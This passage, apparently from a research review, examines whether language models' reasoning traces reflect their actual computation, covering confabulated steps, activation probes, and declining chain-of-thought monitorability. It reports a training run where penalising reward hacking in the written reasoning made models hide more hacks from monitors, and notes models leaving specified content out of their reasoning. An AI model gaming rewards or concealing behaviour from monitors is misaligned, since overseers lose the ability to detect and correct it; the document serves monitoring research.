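In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces from nine open models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they converted the model's activations into next-token probabilities and counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

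Automatic detectors sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58%, was the "confabulated step", in which the probability of the answer barely changes. In one example, a model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path", which ThinkARM's rules would label *verify*.

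Both signals track only the correct answer, so a model that is firmly committed to a wrong one counts as uncommitted. The activations may also show only that the model is about to write the answer, not that it has worked it out. On one mathematics problem, the full reasoning was in the text before the activations showed any commitment. The model had derived that an expression is at least 16, but the probability of the answer 16 was still 0.00. It was 1.00 after the next sentence, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16".

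Much of the text in confabulated steps seems to contribute little to the model's answer. Li and colleagues found that replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. These interventions are better evidence than their finding that the answer never changed during 1,704 confabulated steps, which is nearly true by definition because they selected the steps for their stable probabilities.

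Three language models acted as judges, reading the text of 300 cases and choosing one of the five types for each. Their majority vote matched the label from the activations in only 24% of cases. The judges chose "premature convergence" 82% of the time, meaning that the model settled on its answer at least two steps before stating it. Li and colleagues take the low match as evidence that idle steps look like real deliberation.

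Part of the disagreement could come from comparing labels for whole traces with labels for single steps. Suppose a model settles on its answer at step 2 and states it at step 12. A judge who can give the trace only one label will reasonably choose premature convergence, while the detectors may correctly flag premature convergence once and confabulated steps nine times.

Li and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, but they also estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps occurred in traces that the detectors did not flag for premature convergence. Unless the judges applied a much looser definition of premature convergence than the detectors did, the difference between traces and steps can account for only a small part of the mismatch. Overlap between the types probably adds to the mismatch, because when more than one type is correct, a judge and the detectors can assign different ones.

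The 24% should also be compared with chance. If the sample held equal numbers of the five types, a judge who always answered "premature convergence" would match 20% of the labels. The kappa would then be (0.24 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.05, hardly better than chance. With a different mix, 24% could be well above chance. In a cleaner test, the judges would label the same single steps as the detectors, could choose several types, and would see only the text. The judges in this test also saw summary signals from the analysis.

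The five labels describe how the text and the activations disagree, which no labeller of plans and checks tries to determine. The 24% figure therefore doesn't measure how accurately step types are labelled. A labeller could identify every check correctly without knowing which ones were idle.

### Step types inside the model

Step types correspond to patterns in the model's activations. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* tested this on three models' correct responses to mathematics and theorem questions. GPT-5 labelled spans of the text with types such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the activations in some of the spans, then tested it on the rest.

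| Information given to the classifier | AUC, Qwen3-8B | AUC, Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the span | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Wording and position don't explain the whole result. The classifier for Qwen3-8B still reached 0.919 on spans with vocabulary typical of a different type. Hiding the earlier reasoning from the model changed the signal at the start of a span, so the signal also depends on what came before.

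This is good evidence that the labels are more than a reader's invention. But the word-based comparison ignored word order, and the labels themselves came from the text. The result shows that the model represents the role of the text it is writing, but not that the text plays that role in producing the answer. A model could also represent an idle check, one that doesn't affect the answer, as a check, so a large share of the steps could still be idle.

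Measurements of the model's computation give less support to the links between steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure from *Thought Anchors* based on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. The measure is how much the token probabilities of a later step change when attention to an earlier step is blocked. For QwQ-32B's traces on competition problems, it predicted the links better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the nearest earlier ones.

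Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal dependencies don't reflect the structure of the text, but there may be more ordinary explanations for their results. If step 9 uses a result from step 2 that step 7 restates, the model can read it from step 7, and blocking step 2 will have little effect. Nearby steps may also influence a later step's wording without supplying any premises. Many of the links in the dependency graph came from an automatic labeller that agreed only moderately with people. Still, a link in the graph is a claim about the written argument, and a researcher needs separate evidence to treat it as a cause.

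### Training that silences the text

Training can remove a behaviour from the trace without removing it from the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the penalty on shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

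Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. A researcher who relied on hacking-related terms would have reported an improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the text caused the decline in mentions, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

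The same could happen to any step type that training rewards or penalises. If a developer penalises hesitation in the trace, a fall in *monitor* steps may reflect only a change in style. This problem resembles the earlier example of a labeller missing tersely worded checks, but a better labeller can't fix it because the evidence is no longer in the text.

### Comparing generations of models

Newer models can do more without writing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that let monitors follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated.

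According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

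The AIME competition allows an average of 12 minutes per problem, so newer models may be able to solve many of the problems in published studies of step types without writing out any steps. They may still write long traces, but unlike DeepSeek-R1, they might not need them to solve the problems.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for the causes of such changes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model, but expect monitoring through the trace to become harder as models improve.

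Looped models run the same layers several times before writing each token, so they can compute more without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two such models and found that the amount of written reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks. Two traces of equal length can therefore come from very different amounts of computation.

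A difference in how often two generations of a model write checks is hard to interpret, because the newer model may be able to answer more questions without writing out its reasoning. Suppose an older model can answer 20 of 100 questions without writing, and a newer one can answer those 20 and 50 more. If each model writes a check only on the questions it has to work out in writing, and on all of those, the older model will write checks in 80 traces and the newer one in 30. The newer model writes fewer checks because it needs written reasoning for fewer questions, not because it has become careless.

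A researcher can address this by first having both models answer every question without written reasoning, then comparing traces only on the questions that neither model can answer that way. In the example, 30 questions remain, and both models check their work on all of them. The researcher could also interrupt the traces to ask for early answers, then compare the steps before the answer last changed separately from those after it.

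The remedy has a drawback because it leaves only the hardest questions. The older model may fail many of them even with a trace, and researchers would then be comparing its failed attempts with the newer model's successes. They also need to know whether either developer's training put pressure on the reasoning text. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for this information, and in Google's example, judging by the mentions of shortcuts alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.
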